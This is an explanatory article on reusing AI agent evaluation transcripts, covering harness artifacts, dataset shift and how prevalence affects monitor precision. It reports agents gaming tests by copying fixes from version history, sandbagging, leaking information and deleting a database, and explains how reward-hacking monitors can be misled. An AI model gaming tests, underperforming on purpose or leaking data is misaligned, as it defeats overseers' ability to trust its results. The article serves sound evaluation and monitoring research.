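# Reusing AI agent evaluation transcripts for a new purpose: when the conclusions still hold

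## Agent evaluation transcripts and what they are reused for

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions. It runs commands, edits files or queries a database, reads the output, and acts again. In an agent evaluation, an evaluator sets the agent a task in a controlled computing environment, lets it work until it finishes or runs out of time, and grades the result. Evaluators usually publish only the share of tasks the agent passed. But each attempt also produces a transcript, which records the instructions the agent received, the text it wrote, the tools it called, what those tools returned, and the score. Researchers also call a transcript a log, a trace or a trajectory.

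Transcripts are expensive to make and contain much more than the score, so people go back to them. Reuse means using existing transcripts to answer a question other than the one the evaluators had in mind when they ran the test. A conclusion that was sound in the original test can be wrong in the new use, and nothing in the data file shows the difference.

### From instructions to score

SWE-bench makes a convenient example. Its tasks are real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves a task when its change to the code makes the project's hidden tests pass. Around the model sits a scaffold: the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a language model into an agent. The scaffold, the sandbox (the isolated computer where the agent works), the logging and the grader together make up the harness. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for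 credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide the record of a run into inputs, execution and outputs, and trace each piece to the component that produced it. (Their own use of "harness" is narrower and leaves the scaffold out.)

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. The benchmark supplies the bug report and a copy of the project's code. The scaffold adds instructions, a list of tools and the conditions for stopping. The model provider may add its own system prompt.

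The model then writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a search for the function named in the bug report. The sandbox runs the search and the scaffold passes the result back to the model. The cycle repeats as the model opens a file, changes a line, runs a test, gets an error and tries something else. A run can take a few tool calls or thousands, and it ends when the model submits its work or hits a limit on steps, time or cost.

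The output on SWE-bench is a patch, a list of changed lines. As *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes, the harness replays that patch in a separate container. The grader runs the hidden tests there rather than in the environment where the agent worked. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the grader checks the agent's own environment. Other benchmarks grade by matching text or by asking another language model to apply a rubric. Because graders make mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision next to the submission.

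| Stage | Content on SWE-bench | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Bug report, project code | Benchmark |
| Inputs | Agent instructions, tool list, limits | Scaffold, sometimes also the model's provider |
| Execution | Reasoning, messages, tool calls | Model |
| Execution | Command output, error messages | Sandbox, by way of the scaffold |
| Outputs | Patch | Model, by way of the scaffold |
| Outputs | Test results, pass or fail | Grader |

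Readers of a transcript can easily attribute to the model something that another component caused. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report a case in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, involving a benchmark of web research tasks called AssistantBench. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models therefore answered with an explanation of why they were abstaining, which the grader marked as wrong, and accuracy fell. To someone with only the model's messages, the model would appear unable to follow instructions.

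### Public archives and their gaps

Evaluators keep transcripts partly to defend their scores. Kirgis and colleagues argue that without logs the public has to take benchmark results on trust, and they want developers to release logs by default. They expect resistance because published logs can leak test material into the training data of later models and expose trade secrets or private information, so their proposal includes redaction and restricted access for independent evaluators.

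The other reason is cost. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, and published all the logs to encourage research on agent behaviour. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments, the unit in which models read and write), or roughly 115,000 per run. The average run cost under two dollars, but the cost of an evaluation varied widely. One on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost about $13, while one on the web-navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web cost over $450. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Collections have grown quickly since. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* uses about 154,000 transcripts, seven times as many, from a single research project.

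Developers who want a place on the public SWE-bench leaderboard submit their results, and the benchmark's maintainers publish them in an archive. When Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, read the archive for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that humans had checked, it held 168 submissions from October 2023 to September 2026, or 84,000 task results, which no single group had to pay for. Researchers now treat the archive as a common resource. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses 9,374 transcripts from 19 of the submitted agents, and Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, assembled 64,380 transcripts from the archive and Docent, a platform for storing and searching transcripts.

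The archive was not designed for these studies, and its records are inconsistent and incomplete. Ma and colleagues found no common format across 43 scaffolds and had to use 45 separate parsers. They dropped submissions that recorded only the final patch, since those contain a score but no record of what the agent did. The data in *Beyond Resolution Rates* has gaps where runs timed out or the infrastructure failed. Bulut counted 34 submissions that do not disclose their model, and excluded two whose files were broken. One of these reported a success rate of 69.6% in its summary, while its task-by-task file marked every task as a failure.

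For safety work, the most serious gap in transcripts is missing reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a model's intent often appears in its reasoning before its actions reflect it, but outside evaluators of the leading commercial models mostly cannot see that reasoning. OpenAI tells developers that its models' reasoning tokens are not visible through its programming interface. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting gives access to the raw text. Evaluators can request a summary, written by a different model, and the newest Claude models return an empty field unless they do. Among older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. An archive that spans a couple of years can therefore hold one model's full reasoning, a summary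 of another's, and an empty field for a third, which does not mean that the third model acted without reasoning.

### Three reuses, and how they differ from ordinary review

Developers can reuse transcripts to train and test monitors, which are models or classifiers that score transcripts for some behaviour of concern. One such behaviour is reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score in a way that breaks the intent of the task. On SWE-bench, for example, some agents found the bug fix they were meant to write in the project's version history, where later code was still accessible. A developer can collect such runs and check whether a monitor distinguishes them from legitimate ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has released a labelled set of its own transcripts for this kind of work.

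Researchers also use old results to build new benchmarks. Bulut used the SWE-bench submissions to estimate how hard each task is, then used the stored results to simulate a shorter test that chooses each task to match the agent's performance so far. After 25 tasks, the agents' estimated abilities correlated at .98 with the estimates from the full benchmark.

Incident investigators may use the same transcripts for a different purpose. Kapoor and colleagues read transcripts from a simulated airline service and found that some agents had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. If a real booking agent did the same to a customer, investigators would naturally look in those transcripts for a precedent, and they might be inclined to read them as an explanation.

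This differs from ordinary transcript review, in which evaluators read transcripts to check the score they are about to report. For example, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a review by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. The institute had run agents based on nine models on 71 hacking exercises, with about ten attempts per model on each exercise. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. The institute wanted to know whether the pass rates reflected what the models could do, and found that sometimes they did not. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also reads transcripts to find cheating and other measurement faults in its evaluations, as it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts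 from AI Agent Evaluations*.

In ordinary review, the evidence and the conclusion concern the same agents on the same tasks. When transcripts are reused, the evidence comes from a source setting, the conditions under which the transcripts were made, while the new conclusion is meant to apply to a target setting. Suppose someone used the institute's refusals to train a monitor that detects refusals by customer-service agents. Even if the list of refusals were accurate and the original pass rates had been measured carefully, that would not show that a refusal to hack a server resembles a refusal to issue a refund.

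### Measuring a monitor

A positive example is a transcript labelled as showing the behaviour of concern, and a benign transcript is one labelled as not showing it. A monitor's true positive rate is the share of positive examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign transcripts that it flags.

Kirgis and colleagues give figures showing that a judge can have a high true positive rate and still have a high false positive rate. They gave two language models transcripts of failed runs from a customer-service benchmark of 50 tasks and asked whether the benchmark was to blame. They then checked the tasks by hand and judged 25 faulty and 25 sound. GPT-5 had flagged 23 of the faulty tasks and 12 of the sound ones, a true positive rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flagged 24 and 9, or 96% and 36%. These judges were looking for bad tasks,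 but the rates are calculated the same way for a monitor looking for bad behaviour.

How far to trust a flag also depends on prevalence, the share of transcripts in a setting that show the behaviour. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty, and 24 of Sonnet's 33 flags (73%) were right. If the judge had the same true-positive and false-positive rates on 1,000 transcripts of which only 10 were positive, it would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 356 of the 990 benign ones. Fewer than 3% of its flags would then be right, solely because the behaviour is rarer.

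Both rates also depend on the score threshold the operator sets for raising a flag. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen benign transcript. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. For example, a monitor that ranks every positive example above 95% of the benign transcripts and below the other 5% has an AUROC of 0.95. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of benign transcripts has to set the threshold within that top 5%, above every positive example, so the monitor will catch none of them.

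### Validity belongs to a use

Designers of school and psychological tests have long dealt with this problem. Their main reference in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other professional bodies. It defines validity as how well theory and evidence support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. On this definition, a test has no validity in itself, and the *Standards* call the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

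A school that uses a mathematics test to place students in courses needs evidence that the course requires certain skills, that the test covers them, and that students with high scores do better in the course. The *Standards* state explicitly that, even with this evidence, the school may not assume that the scores are valid for deciding promotions or evaluating teachers. Judging teachers by the scores would require evidence that differences between classes come from the teaching, and the placement research included none.

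Critics of the definition object that it conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. Shepard (2016) acknowledges a century of disagreement about validity, but considers it progress that the definition treats interpretation and use as one idea. The dispute matters less for transcripts, because reuse tends to change both what a label has to mean and what people do with it.

On the SWE-bench leaderboard, "resolved" means that the agent's patch passed the hidden tests, and the test run is good evidence for that. A developer who needs benign transcripts for a reward-hacking monitor might use the resolved ones. This use assumes that the agent solved the problem honestly, but an agent that copied the fix from the version history can also pass the tests. The developer therefore still needs an argument that the resolved transcripts show honest solutions.

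Such an argument starts from the new claim and sets out what would have to be true for it to hold. Each of those propositions needs its own support, and the *Standards* warn that strong evidence for one does not reduce the need for evidence on the others. The *Standards* also require anyone who uses a test in a way its developer did not support to supply the evidence for that use. For transcripts, that is the person who reuses them. But the facts the argument needs, such as the full prompts, the scaffold version and the model name, are usually held by whoever ran the original test. For 34 of the SWE-bench submissions, the public record lacks even the model name.

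## Conditions under which a result carries over to a new use

Anyone who reuses transcripts has to say which facts about the old runs would also be true of the new ones. Statisticians study this problem under the names dataset shift and transportability. Their results apply to transcripts if one treats each transcript as a random draw from a distribution.

Let $x$ stand for a transcript and $y$ for its label, with $y=1$ for a positive example and $y=0$ for a benign one. How often a given pair turns up depends on the tasks, the models and the harness. It also depends on whether the evaluators told the agent to misbehave (elicitation) and on which runs somebody later kept (selection):

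$$p_s(x,y)=p(x,y\mid \text{tasks, models, harness, elicitation, selection})$$

The subscript marks the source setting. The target distribution $p_t(x,y)$ has the same form, with different values on the right-hand side. Selection is easy to overlook because no single transcript shows it. If a team keeps only the runs with surprisingly high scores, every run is authentic, but the proportion that involve cheating is probably far higher than in the full evaluation.

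### What it means for a result to hold

A result here is something computed from the distribution, such as a pass rate or a monitor's true positive rate. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) call a result directly transportable if it has the same value in the source and target settings. Their broader term, transportability, also covers results that change, if one can compute the target value from the source results and whatever is observable in the target.

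Their running example is a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at each age. New Yorkers are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, a researcher can average the Los Angeles effects using New York's ages:

$$R_t=\sum_k p_t(k)\,R_s(k)$$

Here $R_s(k)$ is the source result for group $k$, and $p_t(k)$ is that group's share of the target.

Suppose the trial recorded language proficiency instead of age, and the two cities differ in proficiency. The trial result carries over without adjustment if New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but acquire language skills earlier, though it may not if the cities differ in age. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that the choice of formula depends on what caused the difference in proficiency.

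Transcript length can mislead in the same way because it is only a rough proxy for task difficulty. If the target's transcripts are twice as long as the source's, the tasks may be harder, which would make the old pass rate too optimistic. But the new logging software may instead be recording every tool output twice, in which case adjusting the pass rate for length would introduce an error. Deciding between these explanations requires knowledge of the harness as well as the lengths.

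Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams that mark every mechanism that might differ between two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. They complain that the literature on generalising results mostly lists threats, because naming threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism. But a result carries over only if some mechanisms are assumed to be the same, so a researcher who marks every mechanism as possibly different has no grounds for applying the result to a new setting.

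### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Each standard kind of shift changes one factor.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, the kinds of transcript | $p(y\mid x)$ | A monitor built on bug fixes now reads data-analysis runs |
| Label shift | $p(y)$, the prevalence | $p(x\mid y)$ | Cheating looks the same as before but is ten times rarer |
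| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$, what a transcript means | Possibly $p(x)$ | Copying a fix from the version history is cheating in the test and the assigned job in the target |

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses a pneumonia outbreak to show why it matters whether one assumes label shift or covariate shift. During the outbreak, more people have pneumonia but the disease produces the same symptoms as before, which is label shift. A doctor who assumed covariate shift would hold the probability of pneumonia given a cough constant, even though the outbreak raises it.

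The direction of causation helps in choosing between label shift and covariate shift. Label shift is a natural assumption in diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input determines the label. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) explains that if the mechanism that turns inputs into labels is independent of the inputs, a change in the inputs is no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

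Some transcript labels describe a condition set before the run, and others describe its outcome. For example, "instructed to underperform" is true before the run starts and affects what the agent writes, while "passed the hidden tests" is determined by running the finished patch. The assumptions needed to reuse an archive can therefore depend on which label the new study uses.

Data alone are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a work on estimating prevalence in a new population. In practice, a move to a new use can also combine all three kinds of shift.

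### Prevalence and the worth of a flag

Under pure label shift, a monitor's true positive rate, false positive rate and AUROC stay the same, because each depends only on how the monitor scores positive transcripts, benign transcripts, or both. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls as the behaviour gets rarer, as it did for the judge of customer-service transcripts. The count used in that example also gives a general formula for precision.

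Take $N$ transcripts with prevalence $\pi$, and write $T$ for the true positive rate and $F$ for the false positive rate. The monitor flags $T\pi N$ positive examples and $F(1-\pi)N$ benign transcripts. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels $N$:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{T\pi}{T\pi+F(1-\pi)}$$

METR (2025) reports a true positive rate of 87% at a false positive rate of 5% for its best reward-hacking monitor.

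| Prevalence | Positive examples | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 9,200 | 8,004 | 4,540 | 64% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 870 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 87 | 4,995 | 1.7% |

The 9.2% is the share of natural reward hacks among the natural hacks and benign runs in METR's hand-reviewed data (103 of 1,117). METR warns that, because of how it chose the runs, such frequencies do not measure how often models really behave this way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmark builders generally set prevalence far above any rate in deployment. The precision they report is therefore a poor guide to precision in deployment.

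A better detection rate barely helps at low prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, a monitor that caught every positive example but flagged 5% of benign transcripts would still have a precision of only 2%. With the original 87% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.09%, or about one benign transcript in 1,150, for half the flags to be right. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false alarm rate also limits the performance of software that watches computer networks for break-ins.

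*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports similar measured rates. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, caught 31 of 38 calls in which an agent leaked information (82%). It also flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused. Only 24% of its flags were real leaks, roughly what the formula gives for a prevalence of 2%. These rates are per call. An episode contains many calls, and 59% of episodes had at least one flag, so an operator who halted an agent at the first flag would stop most runs. Anyone reusing such a figure needs to check whether it is per call or per transcript.

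Low precision also causes problems when someone builds a dataset from a monitor's flags. At 1% prevalence, 85% of the flagged transcripts in the example would be benign, but the new dataset would label them all as positive. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) adds that the errors in such a dataset are systematic. The same rule selected the true and the false positives, so both have the features the monitor looks for. A second monitor trained on the dataset's labels could learn the first one's mistakes and appear accurate when tested against those labels.

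If label shift is the only change, correcting for it is easy. One weights each source transcript by $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, the ratio of its label's share in the target to its share in the source. This requires the target prevalence, which Lipton and colleagues estimate from the monitor's own flags. If the monitor flags a fraction $f$ of target transcripts, then $f=0.87\pi+0.05(1-\pi)$, and so

$$\pi=\frac{f-0.05}{0.82}$$

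A flag rate of 5.8% implies a prevalence of about 1%, but this estimate is sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate had risen from 5% to 5.8% in the target, the monitor would produce the same number of flags with no misbehaviour.

Operators can guard against that drift by setting the threshold on benign transcripts from the target, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends. This fixes the false positive rate regardless of prevalence and requires no positive examples. However, if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 3% of benign transcripts, any threshold that flags anything will have a false positive rate of at least 3%.

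### Mixtures and reweighting

Label shift assumes that positive examples look the same in both settings, and they may not. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of easy cases and 40% of subtle ones. With nine easy cases for every subtle one, its overall true positive rate is

$$0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.40=89.5\%$$

With the proportions reversed, it is

$$0.10\times0.95+0.90\times0.40=45.5\%$$

The monitor and its performance on each kind of case are unchanged, and only the mix of cases is different. This is covariate shift, so the calculation is the same one used to apply the Los Angeles trial's results to New York.

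The general version weights individual transcripts instead of groups. For any quantity $\ell$ that one wants to average, such as the monitor's error,

$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_s[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

A transcript three times as common in the target as in the source gets a weight of three. The identity is exact under covariate shift because multiplying $p_s(x)$ by $w(x)$ gives $p_t(x)$, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in the source and the target. Researchers already apply this idea to evaluation data. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) reweights a model's results on an existing coding benchmark to predict its score on a new one, and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) reweights scores to match the mix of inputs expected in deployment.

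Reweighting makes an estimate less precise. Suppose the source has 900 easy cases and 100 subtle ones, and the target mix is 10% easy and 90% subtle. Each easy case gets a weight of 1/9 and each subtle one a weight of 9. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is then about 123. The 1,000 transcripts give an estimate about as precise as 123 transcripts drawn from the target would, because the 100 subtle cases account for 90% of the total weight.

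### Cases the source never contained

The overlap condition requires that everything that can occur in the target have some chance of occurring in the source. If the source has no subtle cases, the weight for a subtle case is undefined because its denominator is zero. In the example, we would then know only that the monitor catches 95% of easy cases. In a target that is 90% subtle, its true positive rate could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%, and more transcripts of easy cases would not narrow the range.

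*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a small example of a failure that cannot be detected from the available data. In a version adapted to transcripts, every cheating run in the source is short and reads the version history, while every honest run is long and does not. A monitor that flags short runs and one that flags reading the history both score perfectly. In the target, the cheating runs still read the history but are long, and the honest runs are short. The history monitor is still perfect, but the length monitor is wrong about every transcript. Neither the labelled source transcripts nor unlabelled target transcripts would show which monitor to choose.

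Analysts often respond to poor overlap by dropping the target cases that have no counterpart in the source. *DOLCE* (2025) objects that this changes the population under study, which is a problem when the dropped cases are the ones of interest. Much safety work is concerned with such cases. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a monitor catches unfamiliar forms of misbehaviour learns little from an estimate restricted to familiar ones.

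Long records make overlap harder to achieve. In *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove that if each case has at least a 5% chance of coming from either population, no classifier can tell the populations apart with more than 95% accuracy. This suggests checking overlap by training a classifier to distinguish source transcripts from target transcripts. A single line of the scaffold's instructions can reveal the setting, so the classifier will often be almost perfectly accurate, which means that overlap has failed for the full text.

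Landesberg and Narayan (2025) encountered the problem with ordinary chat replies in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They logged one model configuration's responses to 4,961 prompts and reweighted them to estimate how good other configurations' responses would be. The raw weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was under 1% of the data. Stabilising the weights raised it to over 80%, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance.

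The reason was low coverage, as only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the region where a genuinely different configuration would put 90% of its own. Effective sample size cannot detect missing transcripts because it measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the existing ones. The team ranked 94% of pairs correctly when it generated fresh responses and scored them with a judge calibrated on a small set of trusted labels. Landesberg and Narayan also show that coverage shrinks exponentially with text length, so it would be even lower for agent transcripts of 100,000 tokens.

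One option is to reweight the transcripts using a short summary of each, such as task type and difficulty, for which overlap between the old and new uses is plausible. This requires the extra assumption that nothing left out of the summary affects the result.

### When the same transcript means something else

That assumption can fail even when covariate shift holds for the complete record, because missing fields can turn a correctable covariate shift into concept shift. For example, an agent may copy a fix from the version history. If the transcript includes the instructions, a reader can see whether the agent was solving a test problem or carrying out a maintainer's request to reuse that fix. If the archive has dropped the instructions, the transcripts of these two cases may be identical but need opposite labels. Johansson and colleagues show that discarding information can have this effect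 in general, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) works through further examples.

Reweighting cannot correct concept shift, because weights change how much a transcript counts but not its label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift and reports that no known prevalence-estimation method is designed to deal with it.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a related limit for language models that judge answers and attach a probability to each verdict. No method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee that those probabilities are accurate in the target without assumptions about how labels relate to inputs there. This is because two targets can contain the same texts and scores but different true labels, and any correction made without target labels would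 be the same for both.

A few labels from the target help more than one might expect. Afrin and Shihab tested judges on 1,176 transfers across eight domains, from mathematics to summarisation. A correction fitted to 24 labelled items from the old domain did harm in 34% of transfers, while one fitted to 16 from the new domain did harm in 9%. The two corrections also differed in form, which may explain part of the gap. Landesberg and Narayan likewise have experts or a trusted stronger judge label a small sample from each target, then check whether the old calibration is still right on average. In their tests, it was still right for three configurations but not for a deliberately unhelpful one. If the check fails, they recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score.

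### What different claims require

How much of this matters depends on the claim. One transcript is enough to show that an agent can do something, provided the transcript is authentic and correctly labeled, and nobody prompted the agent in a way the claim excludes. For example, if an agent was told to fail a test and did, the transcript shows that it can follow such an instruction, but not whether it would fail on purpose unasked. How common the behavior is and the mix of transcripts don't matter for this kind of claim. Kirgis and colleagues therefore set a different burden of proof for safety reviews, where a handful of incidents may be enough. If the incident is a coding agent deleting a database, reviewers can check every search hit by hand, so they should design the search to miss as few incidents as possible.

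The opposite claim, that agents do not do this, is much harder to support. If 1,000 independent runs contain no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies to the target only if the runs are representative of it.

A finding that one monitor or model is better than another carries over to a new setting only if their order stays the same, though their scores may change. Suppose monitor A catches 95% of easy cases and 40% of subtle ones, while monitor B catches 85% and 70%. If 90% of the cases are easy, A catches more overall, 89.5% to 83.5%. If only 10% are easy, B catches more, 71.5% to 45.5%. The mix would not affect the order if one monitor were better on both kinds of case. Agent rankings often change between settings. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks, where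 1 would mean identical rankings.

Estimating a rate for a new use requires a representative sample of that use, or a source sample with adequate overlap and known weights. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that specifying a distribution does not establish that future use will follow it, so reweighting to a plausible mix of deployment tasks is not enough. The problem is worse with interactive agents, because what users type next depends partly on what the agent has just done. Conversations with an old agent are therefore not a sample of conversations with its replacement, even if the users are the same.

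A causal claim is about what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose agents that write their own tests solve more tasks than agents that do not. Writing tests may help, but agents may also write tests more often on easier tasks, and stronger models may both write more tests and solve more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues recommend statistical controls for model and task when estimating such associations, and advise against causal claims without an experimental or near-experimental design. In this case, an experimenter would run the same model on the same tasks and require tests in a randomly chosen half of the runs. An archive of finished runs supports the causal claim only if the original evaluators varied the instructions in that way, or if the analyst can defend the assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced both the test-writing and the result.

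The effect measured in such an experiment must also carry over. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that findings from one model version on a narrow task may not hold for another. If writing tests helps mainly on hard problems, the benefit will be smaller for a target with easier problems, and the analyst needs the effect at each difficulty level to calculate how much smaller.

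## How the original test harness shapes the transcripts

Much of the text in a transcript comes from the harness, which often also determines when a run ends. Transcripts therefore contain artifacts, which are features caused by how the test was run rather than by the behaviour under study.

A person can mistake an artifact for a choice the agent made. A classifier can also go wrong in another way. If most of the positive examples came from one scaffold and most of the benign transcripts from another, it can score well just by recognising the scaffold, a problem researchers also met in simulated network traffic. (Several of the papers below use "framework" or "harness" for the scaffold alone.)

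### Instructions, tools and file paths

Prompt wording can make a model appear to have a habit. If one scaffold's instructions require a test after every edit and another's don't mention tests, the same model will probably look more careful in the first. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a source-code comparison of 13 open-source coding scaffolds, cites an experiment in which prompts that added or removed testing changed success rates by at most 2.6 percentage points, so the habit may also reveal little about the model's ability.

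Scaffolds can also give the agent information that a later reader doesn't know about. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most studies using ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, give the agent a full list of feasible actions at every step and rarely flag this as an assumption. An agent that never tries an impossible action looks well informed in those transcripts, but it is choosing from the list it was given.

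Harnesses differ in which tools they give the model and how many; Rombaut counted from 0 to 37. In Aider, the user selects the files and the model writes its edits as plain text, so the model calls no tools. In mini-swe-agent, the only tool is a shell. A monitor that looks for calls to an editing tool would find no edits in transcripts from either harness.

The same model can also work differently in different scaffolds. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the scaffold's own editing tool in a generic scaffold and 92.4% in Claude Code. A monitor built from Claude Code transcripts might flag file edits made through the shell as possible attempts to avoid the logged editing tool, because such edits are unusual there. In the generic scaffold, where shell edits are routine,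 it would flag them constantly.

File paths appear in nearly every command. If a team keeps its positive examples under one directory name and its benign runs under another, a classifier can separate them perfectly by the name. Paths can also cause errors in the software that prepares transcripts for analysis. Badertdinov and Golubev's parser uses them to detect whether an agent changed a test file, a common warning sign of reward hacking. The parser's labels for the kind of file an action touched matched the consensus of six language models only 77.0% of the time.

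### Limits, error messages and retries

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several scaffolds on three benchmarks of computer tasks and looked at how the runs ended. The OpenHands scaffold stops a run after repeated identical failures. It stopped 55 runs for this reason, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit without the required content. In one run, Kimi finished designing a solution, sent the same malformed edit four times, and was cut off before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. Someone looking for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) could read the OpenHands transcript as evidence that Kimi knew the answer and withheld it.

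Another scaffold, PI, has no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned. PI also ends a run when the model's reply exceeds the output limit, whereas openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to score above zero. A reply that breaks off mid-sentence may therefore mark a failed run in PI but not in openJiuwen.

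Some harness messages are designed to correlate with failure. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a harness that adds status lines to what the agent sees. The thresholds for the lines about stalling and the remaining step budget are set so that each line appears on at most 5% of the steps in successful runs. A classifier trained to predict failure could do well by detecting those lines, but that would not work in a harness without them.

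A harness can also send the model false messages. When Agentless uses Anthropic's models, it answers every edit with "File is successfully edited" and applies the edits later, so the model never sees what happened to the file. If the model then reports that a broken edit worked, it would be a mistake to call this deception.

Retries and replays affect how many errors a reader finds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) treats an invalid call followed by a corrected one as a recovered error, but a plain count of error messages would include it as a fault. AutoCodeRover may hide the error, because it uses a second model to turn the first model's request into a properly formatted call, with up to five attempts. When DARS-Agent explores an alternative, it resets the sandbox and replays all the earlier commands, so in a complete command log the agent would wrongly appear to be stuck in a loop.

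Entire runs can also be missing from the transcripts. Li and colleagues reran tasks hit by infrastructure failures and counted only the last run. SWE-agent can make several full attempts, each with a different model, and have a reviewer model choose the best. An archive of only the chosen attempts would overstate how often a single attempt succeeds.

### Compaction and missing records

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so most scaffolds shorten the history during a long run, which is called context compaction. Rombaut found seven strategies for it in the 13 scaffolds he studied. SWE-agent hides older tool outputs from the model but keeps them in the log, while Aider overwrites old messages with a summary.

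These two designs can cause opposite errors. In a complete log, a reader may see a warning at step 5 and the agent ignoring it at step 80, and mistake this for deliberate disobedience when the scaffold had removed the warning from the model's view in between. In an overwritten log, the agent may seem to use a password it never looked up, because the record of the lookup is gone. Compaction can also make an agent open the same file twice, which a classifier may count as aimless repetition.

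Logs can also be incomplete. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a long research run in which the main agent launched 79 sub-agents. They could not determine why agents had opened files written by other agents in 558 of 922 recorded accesses. They suggest that harnesses should record file-read results, file versions, and what each sub-agent returned. If the harness doesn't record that a tool failed, an agent's sensible change of plan can look arbitrary.

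In the same run, a language model labelled only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour didn't occur, since the labelling method may have missed it or the transcript may not include the agent's reasoning. This matters most when someone uses unflagged transcripts as benign examples.

### One signal, opposite meanings

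Even a reader who knew about every artifact could misjudge what a real behaviour indicates. Ma and colleagues tested this with 64,380 SWE-bench Verified runs from 126 configurations, each pairing a model with one of 43 scaffolds.

They first separated the model's influence from the scaffold's. They compared 33 models in a single scaffold, mini-swe-agent, and compared scaffolds with the model held fixed, using Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in eight scaffolds each and GPT-4o in six. With the model fixed, the scaffold accounted for between 17% and 90% of the variation in measures of agent behavior. Among runs of a similar shape, the scaffold accounted for more variation than the model in 44 of 63 comparisons. The exception was long, exploratory runs, where the model accounted for more variation in 12 of 18 comparisons.

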